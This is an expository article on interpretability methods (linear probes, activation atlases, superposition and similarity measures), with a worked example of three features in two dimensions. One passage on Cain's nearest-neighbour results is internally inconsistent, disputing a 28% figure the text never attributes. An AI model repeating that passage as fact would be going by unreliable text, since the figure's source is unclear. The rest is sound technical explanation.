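# Linear probes, activation atlases and sparse autoencoders: what each method reveals about a neural network's representations

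## Activations, features and similarity between inputs

A neural network computes its output in steps, each of which represents the input as a long list of numbers. The numbers have no labels or units, so looking at them tells a person almost nothing about what the network has detected in a photograph or a sentence. Linear probes, activation atlases and sparse autoencoders are three methods for interpreting these lists. They also help show which inputs the network processes similarly, since later steps tend to process similar lists in similar ways.

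The methods differ in what the researcher supplies and what they produce. For a linear probe, the researcher chooses a property, labels a set of inputs as having or lacking it, and fits a simple classifier to the network's activations. This gives a score for how well the activations predict the label. An activation atlas needs a large sample of activation vectors but no labels. It produces a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together, with a picture for each region. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained on such a sample, also without labels. It produces a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a sparse code: a long vector, mostly zeros, that records which directions the input uses and how strongly. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a researcher using a probe has to name the concept beforehand, while a sparse autoencoder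 can find concepts that nobody specified.

### Layers and activation vectors

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. In the simplest case, a layer consists of neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the output of the previous layer. A layer's activations, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector. If the layer has d neurons, each vector is a point (or an arrow from the origin) in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Every layer has its own activation space, so a finding about one layer may not hold for the next.

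An image network usually produces many activation vectors per layer for a single image. InceptionV1, the image classifier examined in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), applies the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches of the image, producing a vector of perhaps 512 numbers for each patch.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector per token at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, that vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Some of these additions bring in information from other tokens, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096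 as a typical number of dimensions.

Comparing two whole images or texts requires a rule for getting one vector from each. For the activation atlas, researchers took one random patch from each of a million images. In a large test of probes that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers used the vector of each text's final token. Averaging over all positions is another option, and it could rank the same pairs of inputs differently.

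### Concepts, features and latents

A concept is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as "mentions a living room". A feature is a unit of information that the network is thought to represent, whether or not people have a name for it. A latent is one coordinate of a sparse autoencoder's code. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes in its glossary that a latent belongs to the autoencoder, not to the data. Training an autoencoder always produces latents, but we need evidence to tell whether a given latent matches a feature of the network and whether that feature matches a concept.

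Published papers use "feature" more loosely than this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes means a component inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Peng and colleagues use "feature" for any single number in a layer's output. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text and exists independently of any model. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures in activation space that correspond to a concept people can interpret, including concepts with no natural human description.

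In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully happy with any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two. The second requires a feature to be understandable to people, which excludes a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model might discover before chemists do. They worked with the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, but conceded that it is slightly circular. None of these definitions gives a practical way to list the features of an existing network. Outside artificial settings, then, there is no known list of true features against which to check a method that claims to have found them.

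*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the ideal sparse autoencoder as one whose latents match meaningful concepts one-to-one. The match can fail because one latent mixes unrelated concepts or because several latents duplicate one another. If there are too few latents, some concepts are missing or share a latent with others, and if there are too many, some latents may never activate meaningfully.

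### Features as directions

Most work with probes and sparse autoencoders rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of fixed feature directions. In symbols,

y = Az = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

where y is the activation vector, with d numbers, and z lists the values of m features on the input. The matrix A has one column per feature, and the column ai is the direction of feature i. If a feature is absent, its value is zero and its direction contributes nothing. If it is twice as strong, its direction contributes twice as much.

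Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and a network may need many layers to compute one. Under the hypothesis, only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear. One reason to expect this is that networks compute mostly with linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step. Another is an old observation about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

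Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. In their view, the success of probes, sparse autoencoders and attempts to change a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations supports the weak version. There are counterexamples, such as features that lie along curves, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. The hypothesis concerns only how features are stored. Garg and colleagues use the term "linear accessibility" for the stronger property that a fixed linear function can read each feature back out.

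Activations alone do not determine what the features are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show this by writing the activations as Az, where A contains the feature directions and z the feature values. For any invertible matrix M, Az equals (AM)(M⁻¹z), so a different set of directions with different feature values produces the same activations. Identifying the features therefore requires a further assumption, usually sparsity, which means that only a few of the many possible features are active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also assumes that feature values are never negative.

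Sparsity also affects how many features a layer can represent. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (m > d). A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others that are active at the same time, an error called interference. The overlap can be slight, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

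Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that compressed five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

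Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect under superposition. This is weaker evidence of superposition than it looks, because neurons can respond this way without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features stored at right angles in two dimensions are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but their directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere. The paper's definition of superposition, taken from Prieto and colleagues, is therefore based on the overlap between directions, and it also requires that some decoder can recover the feature values to a stated accuracy.

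### Three features in two dimensions

A small example makes these definitions concrete. Let a layer have two dimensions and three features, with directions

a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.866), a3 = (−0.5, −0.866).

Each direction has length 1 (0.866 is half the square root of 3, rounded), and any two of them are 120 degrees apart. The arrangement is artificial, but Elhage and colleagues' reasoning implies that an equilateral triangle is the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse features in a plane. Four inputs activate the features as follows, always at strength 1.

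| Input | Active features | Feature values z | Activation vector y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.866) |
| D | 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.866) |

The vector for D is a1 + a2 = (1 − 0.5, 0 + 0.866) = (0.5, 0.866). It lies exactly opposite the vector for C, because the three directions add up to zero and so a1 + a2 = −a3.

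Different combinations of features can therefore produce the same vector. The vector (0.5, 0.866) fits both "features 1 and 2, each at strength 1" and "feature 3 at strength −1". The second description is sparser, since it uses one feature instead of two, and only the assumption that feature values cannot be negative rules it out. An input with all three features at equal strength produces (0, 0), as does an input with no features, and Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish those two inputs.

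### Similarity structures

A similarity structure is a rule that gives every pair of inputs a similarity or a distance. For two activation vectors u and v, three rules are common:

- The inner product, u·v = u1v1 + u2v2 + …, grows with the length of the vectors and with how closely they point the same way.
- Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths. It depends on the angle alone and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction).
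- Euclidean distance is the length of u − v, and here a smaller number means more alike.

The values for all pairs form a similarity matrix, with one row and one column per input. All four vectors in the example have length 1, so their inner products equal their cosine similarities.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
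| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order. D is 1 away from both A and B, A and B are 1.73 apart, and C and D are 2 apart.

The matrix reflects both which features two inputs share and how the network happens to have arranged its feature directions. A and B have no feature in common, and neither do C and D, so the inner product of their feature values is 0 in both cases. The inner product of their activations, however, is −0.5 for A and B and −1 for C and D. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The inner product of two activation vectors equals zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the feature values of the two inputs and G = AᵀA is the matrix of inner products between feature directions. Here G has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. C has feature 3 and D has features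 1 and 2, so each of the two feature pairs contributes −0.5, for a total of −1.

### Dependence on coordinates

Inner products, cosines and distances between activation vectors can change even when the network's behavior does not. If the next operation after a layer is linear, multiplying every activation vector by an invertible matrix M and the weights that receive the vectors by M⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. All three measures stay the same if M is a rotation, but other choices of M can change them.

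In the example, let M double the second coordinate. D becomes (0.5, 1.732) and B becomes (−0.5, 1.732), while A stays at (1, 0). D's cosine with A falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and its cosine with B rises from 0.5 to 0.85. C and D remain opposite because any linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on trained networks by transforming the vectors just before the final linear classifier. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbors before and after. The average overlap (neighbors on both lists, divided by neighbors on either) was 0.72, and it was almost the same for a small network trained on color photographs. With lists of ten, an overlap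 of 0.72 means that between eight and nine neighbors stayed. About 16% therefore changed, rather than the roughly 28% Cain reports, which is still a real shift given that the predictions stayed the same.

The extent of this freedom depends on what follows the layer. Many layers apply a function to each neuron separately, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates matter to the computation and a matrix that mixes them would change the output. A privileged basis still doesn't determine how similar two inputs are, because with ReLU one can double a neuron's output and halve the weights applied to it, which is the stretch in the example. The running total in a transformer has no privileged basis, but normalization steps rescale each vector by its size, so arbitrary stretches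 are more likely to change the output there than before a plain linear classifier.

One remedy is to fix the coordinates by a convention such as whitening, which Cain discusses. Whitening rescales activation space so that a sample of vectors spreads equally in all directions. If the sample is A, B and C, the triangle already has this property, so whitening does not change the cosines. Whitening would also undo the stretch. But the cosines then depend on the sample. Adding D to the sample and whitening again changes the cosine between A and B from −0.5 to −0.67, although neither input has changed.

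## Linear probes: testing whether a chosen property can be read from activations

A linear probe predicts a property of the input from an activation vector, using only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted a separate probe at each layer of trained image classifiers and measured how well it predicted the image's class. In ResNet-50, a classifier of photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The classes therefore became easier to separate with a linear function in later layers, although the training objective directly requires this only at the final layer.

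A smaller experiment in the same paper used a network for handwritten digits whose weights were still random. Probes on its later layers had an error of 2%, compared with 8% for probes on the input. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the property in training.

Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the classes that their networks were built to output, but they pointed out that any other labels could be used. Language researchers adopted this idea, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing as a prominent way to analyze language models, though recent studies had shown the method's limits.

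### The procedure

1. The researcher chooses a concept, such as "this statement is true".
2. The researcher collects inputs and labels each one 1 (has the concept) or 0 (lacks it).
3. The network processes every input with its weights frozen, so that fitting the probe cannot change the network.
4. The researcher records the activation vector at one layer and one token position.
5. A fitting procedure finds a linear classifier that predicts the labels from some of these vectors.
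6. The researcher tests the classifier on the remaining vectors, which played no part in the fitting.

A probe's result can depend on the layer and token position it reads. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using the vector at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the main variation among the vectors sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer a little under halfway through each of three language models. A later sweep over ten depths showed that this choice was about as good as the best one.

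Researchers report a probe's accuracy or, often, its AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen input with the concept higher than a randomly chosen input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks inputs, not on the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. With y for the activation vector and t for the label,

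p(t = 1 | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·y + b))).

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimize the cross-entropy, the sum over all training inputs of −log p(correct label). Fitting usually adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to this sum, which keeps the weights small. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical current recipe, which rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 and then fits with λ = 10.

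The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. If μ₁ is the average vector of the inputs with the concept and μ₀ the average of those without it, then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀,

and an input's score is θ·y. A natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

The two directions differ when vectors of the same class spread more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records this spread. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same Gaussian spread in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). This matches the direction of the difference of means if the spread is equal in all directions. Otherwise, logistic regression gives less weight to directions in which the classes vary more. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate the classes without error. Sadeghi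 and Becker note that, as the penalty shrinks, logistic regression then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

In practice, the difference between the two methods' directions varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between them for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the classes overlapped more. The difference of means also tends to be more reproducible. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) tested this by repeatedly splitting the topics in its data into halves and fitting a direction on each half. In one small model, with English text read at the last token, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. In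 Yoruba, both figures were close to zero, so neither method had found a stable direction.

Which direction works better depends on whether the goal is to detect a concept or to change the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between the covariance-adjusted one and the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for changing output was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was.

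### A probe for feature 1

In the running example, inputs A and D activate feature 1, and B and C do not. The average of A and D is (0.75, 0.433) and the average of B and C is (−0.5, 0), so the difference of means is (1.25, 0.433). As its penalty approaches zero, logistic regression gives the direction (1, 0), because the widest gap between the classes is the horizontal gap between B and D.

| Input | Feature 1 | Score, difference of means | Score, logistic regression |
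|---|---|---|---|
| A | active | 1.25 | 1 |
| D | active | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| B | inactive | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| C | inactive | −1.00 | −0.5 |
| Cut-off | | 0.25 | 0 |

Both probes classify all four inputs correctly, but their directions are 19 degrees apart. Logistic regression gives a1, the true direction of feature 1. The difference of means gives a1 − 0.5·a3, because feature 3 occurs in half of the inputs without feature 1 and in none of those with it. Feature 2 occurs in half of each group, so it cancels.

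The outcome reverses if C is replaced with an input that activates no features, whose vector is (0, 0). Feature 2 is then the only other feature, and it is equally common in both groups. The difference of means is exactly a1, while logistic regression gives (0.866, 0.5), which is 30 degrees away. That direction is perpendicular to a2, so feature 2 no longer affects the score. Marks and Tegmark use a case of this kind to argue that logistic regression can miss a feature's direction even when no other property correlates with the label. Logistic regression classifies well, but its weights give the direction that best separates the classes, which depends on what else varies in the data.

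### What a good score supports

A good score on held-out data supports only the claim that a linear function of these activations can predict this label on inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It doesn't show that the network uses the property. Testing that requires experiments that change the activations. A good score also doesn't show that the property is one of the network's features. In the example, a probe for "feature 1 or feature 2 is active" would also score perfectly, since only C lacks both.

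Even this limited claim needs a suitable baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, argues that a successful probe is no surprise, because a model that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another must encode the difference somewhere. The researchers therefore also trained a classifier on surface features of the prompts. The best activation probe reached 0.97, 17 points above that baseline and much further above chance.

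The probe's score supports a claim about the concept only if four more assumptions hold: the concept is well chosen, the labels are right, the score is not due to a correlated property, and the probe has not simply learned to do the task itself.

### The concept and its labels

A probe can only test for the distinction that its labels record. Marks and Tegmark restricted "truth" to the factual accuracy of simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They excluded correct answers to questions, honesty about opinions and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly. They acknowledge that their data still cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because the labels would be the same for all three.

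A high probe score reveals little if the property is easy to predict. Most words, for example, have one usual part of speech (noun, verb and so on), so a probe can score well on this task without revealing much about how a network processes sentences. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) probed the language model BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors did better in only five of the languages, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty about the labels.

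If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a probe that is right about every input scores 95%. Systematic errors are worse because they may not show up in the score. Suppose a labeler overlooks feature 1 whenever feature 2 is also active, and so marks D as lacking feature 1. A straight line still separates A from B, C and D, so the probe gets a perfect score even though it has learned the labeler's mistake.

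### Correlated properties

A probe uses whatever predicts the label in its training data. In the running example, the absence of feature 3 helped predict feature 1, and the difference of means reflects that pattern. A new input that activates features 1 and 3 has the vector (0.5, −0.866). Its score is 0.25, exactly at the cut-off, so the probe cannot classify it. If feature 3 is any stronger, the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as absent.

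Marks and Tegmark examined whether probes that seem to detect truth in language models could instead be detecting how probable the text is under the model. Truth and the model's log-probability had a correlation of 0.85 among statements about which country a city is in, and 0.95 among statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Inserting "not" changed these correlations to −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" remains a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark then trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that was neither true nor false. These probes accurately separated true from false statements about Spanish words, but did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements are often false. Someone who tested only on the Spanish words could have mistaken a probability probe for a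 truth probe.

Training a probe on statements together with their opposites weakens such shortcuts. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models that Marks and Tegmark tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") were over 95% accurate on the Spanish words. The wording is unlikely to explain this accuracy, since the two datasets have almost no words in common.

### Control tasks and selectivity

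A linear probe in d dimensions can fit every possible labeling of d + 1 vectors, unless those vectors all lie in one hyperplane. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a probe could fit random labels on about 4,000 inputs perfectly. Testing the probe on held-out data reveals this, because labels memorized for individual inputs don't help on new inputs.

Testing on held-out data is a weaker check against memorization when the same words appear in both the training and test data. A probe for parts of speech could memorize each word's label during training, then identify the word from its vector at test time. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No linguistic rule predicts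 these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to the first layer of ELMo, a language model, using about 40,000 training sentences. They compared linear probes with small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
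|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one could have achieved most of its score by memorizing. Linear probes memorize less, though 71.2% accuracy on meaningless labels is still a lot of memorization. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have a small lead in accuracy because a probe can identify words more easily there.

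Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check, and researchers have adapted it to newer questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes therefore had to predict labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC lead of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

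Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalize memorization, which is a real part of knowing a language, and that a lookup table would be the ideal solution to the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on a control task, although it had contributed little by itself in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. A vector that makes words easy to identify helps with any labeling of words, including a random one, so low selectivity may reflect the vectors as well as the probe.

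### Description length

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how hard that accuracy was to achieve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty with an imagined transmission. Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99.

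Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the cost has to include getting one. In the online version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels. The total is

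L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a simple rule connects vectors and labels, the probe finds it early and the rest is cheap. If the probe has to memorize, every new word costs bits. A second version charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two gave similar results.

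Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). As expected, the code was longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). On the next layer up, the code lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. They tested ten probe designs on the embedding layer, and eight were more accurate on the random labels, but the random labels never had the shorter code.

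The method can also distinguish a trained network from a random one more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic problem. People often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation contains about a property. The standard measure of this is mutual information, I(T; R), the average reduction in uncertainty about the label T from knowing the representation R. A network computes R from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information (the data-processing inequality), so

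I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. BERT's vectors then contain as much information about parts of speech as the text does, and so would those of an untrained network that gave every sentence different vectors. On this view, researchers would learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that there is no real difference between a representation that encodes a task and a probe that learns it, and that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available.

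Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction. They split a probe's expected cross-entropy into three parts,

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, and the loss alone doesn't reveal which. Their further claim, that selectivity and the alternative criterion of Pimentel and colleagues "highly agree", has weak support. The rank correlations between the two were only 0.09 to 0.16.

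A stronger reply is that mutual information is the wrong quantity. It allows unlimited computation, so an encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

H_V(T | R) is the lowest average of −log p(correct label) that any predictor in the set V can reach from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. The difference, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), is the usable information. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is what a linear probe estimates if V contains only linear classifiers. Usable information can grow through processing, as when someone decrypts a message, so a layer can have more of it than the input.

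The running example shows how large the difference can be. The property "exactly one of features 1 and 2 is active" is true of A and B and false of C and D. If the four inputs are equally likely, the label carries 1 bit. The four vectors are all different, so they contain that whole bit. But the point halfway between A and B lies on the line from C to D, so no straight line can separate the two pairs. The best logistic probe extracts about 0.08 bits.

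Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem and conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. They use the new definition to measure what a layer adds to a baseline, the word's fixed vector. One probe receives the fixed vector together with the layer's vector, another receives the fixed vector together with zeros, and the difference in their scores is the layer's contribution. Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context persists.

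Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) also revised the argument in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They write that the earlier analysis covered only the case of unlimited data, in which nobody would need a pretrained network. With limited data, processing can make a label easier to learn, but it can also make it harder. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors were less useful than ignoring the input. The theorem still holds, but it applies to a quantity that no linear probe measures. It does show that saying a probe reveals what a layer "knows" is too loose unless one also states how the information was read out and from how much data.

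### Probes under distribution shift

A probe's test score applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and in practice this limit often matters. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. It measures agreement with human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on new texts from the same collections and 0.379 on texts from other collections. Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so about 70% of the apparent benefit of using activations disappeared. The paper attributes this to the probes' reliance on the language and topic of the texts, which were correlated with proficiency in the training data.

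*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests by training them on base models from four families and applying them unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. The probes ranked requests about as well as before, although the direction for harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees. They worked less well on new prompts. On an independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. A good AUROC can hide the cut-off problem, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking but can put inputs on the wrong side of the cut-off.

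Other work examines which changes in the input make probes less reliable. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto varied writing style, medical specialty and dataset separately. The direction separating true from false medical statements was largely stable within medicine but failed under some changes of dataset, and question format did not explain the failures. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

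### Why a failed probe does not show absence

When a probe fails on data unlike its training data, the activations may still contain the information, but in a direction the probe did not learn. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) covers probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did badly on others, especially with long answers, but new linear probes trained separately on each dataset performed well. The activations therefore still carried the information, but their relation to the label had changed.

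Probes can also fail on the distribution they were trained on. The property may be present in a form that no linear function can read, like "exactly one of features 1 and 2" in the example, where a nonlinear classifier would easily separate the inputs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a layer can have high total information about a label but little that is linearly usable. Interference from other features can also obscure a property that is stored linearly.

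A probe may also score low because the researcher read the wrong layer or token, or had too few examples. For six languages, Pimentel and colleagues measured less information in BERT's vectors than in fastText's. The true amount cannot be lower, because one can recover the word, and therefore its fastText vector, from BERT's vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data. Like a high score, a low score therefore supports only a narrow claim, that this kind of probe, with this much data, did not find the property at this place in the network.

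## Activation atlases: mapping and picturing a sample of activations

An activation atlas maps a large sample of activation vectors and fills each part of the map with a computer-generated picture of an input that would produce such vectors. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues introduced the method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* and applied it to InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Earlier work had pictured single neurons, but networks rarely use neurons in isolation. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters, and the combinations of neurons shown in an atlas to words.

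### Building an atlas

1. The researchers run a million random images from the network's training data through the network.
2. From each image, they record the activation vector of one random patch, avoiding the edges.
3. An algorithm called UMAP gives each vector a position in two dimensions.
4. The researchers draw a grid over this layout and average the vectors in each cell.
5. For each average, they generate a picture. They can also scale it by the number of vectors in the cell.
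6. They label each cell with the class that its vectors support most.

The procedure takes several minutes to several hours, and the choices made at each step affect the result. Making the pictures is the least familiar step.

### From an activation vector to a picture

Feature visualization starts with an image of random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen objective, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. To picture a single neuron, the objective is the neuron's activation. An atlas needs a picture for a whole vector v, so the objective compares v with the vector h that the image produces at some position. The simplest choice is the dot product h·v (the inner product), but an image can increase it by producing a very long vector that points in a rather different direction. Carter and colleagues therefore used

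(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h·v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ,

which is the dot product times a power of the cosine similarity. A larger n gives more weight to direction.

In the running example, let v be (0.25, 0.433), which points in the same direction as D. An image with only feature 1, at strength 3, has the vector (3, 0) and a dot product of 0.75 with v, more than D's 0.5. But its cosine with v is 0.5, while D's is 1, so with n = 1 the objective is 0.375 for this image and 0.5 for D. *Probing the Probes* (2025) instead divides the dot product by the length of h, so that only direction counts, and uses the result to picture the directions of probes for concepts such as "pool table".

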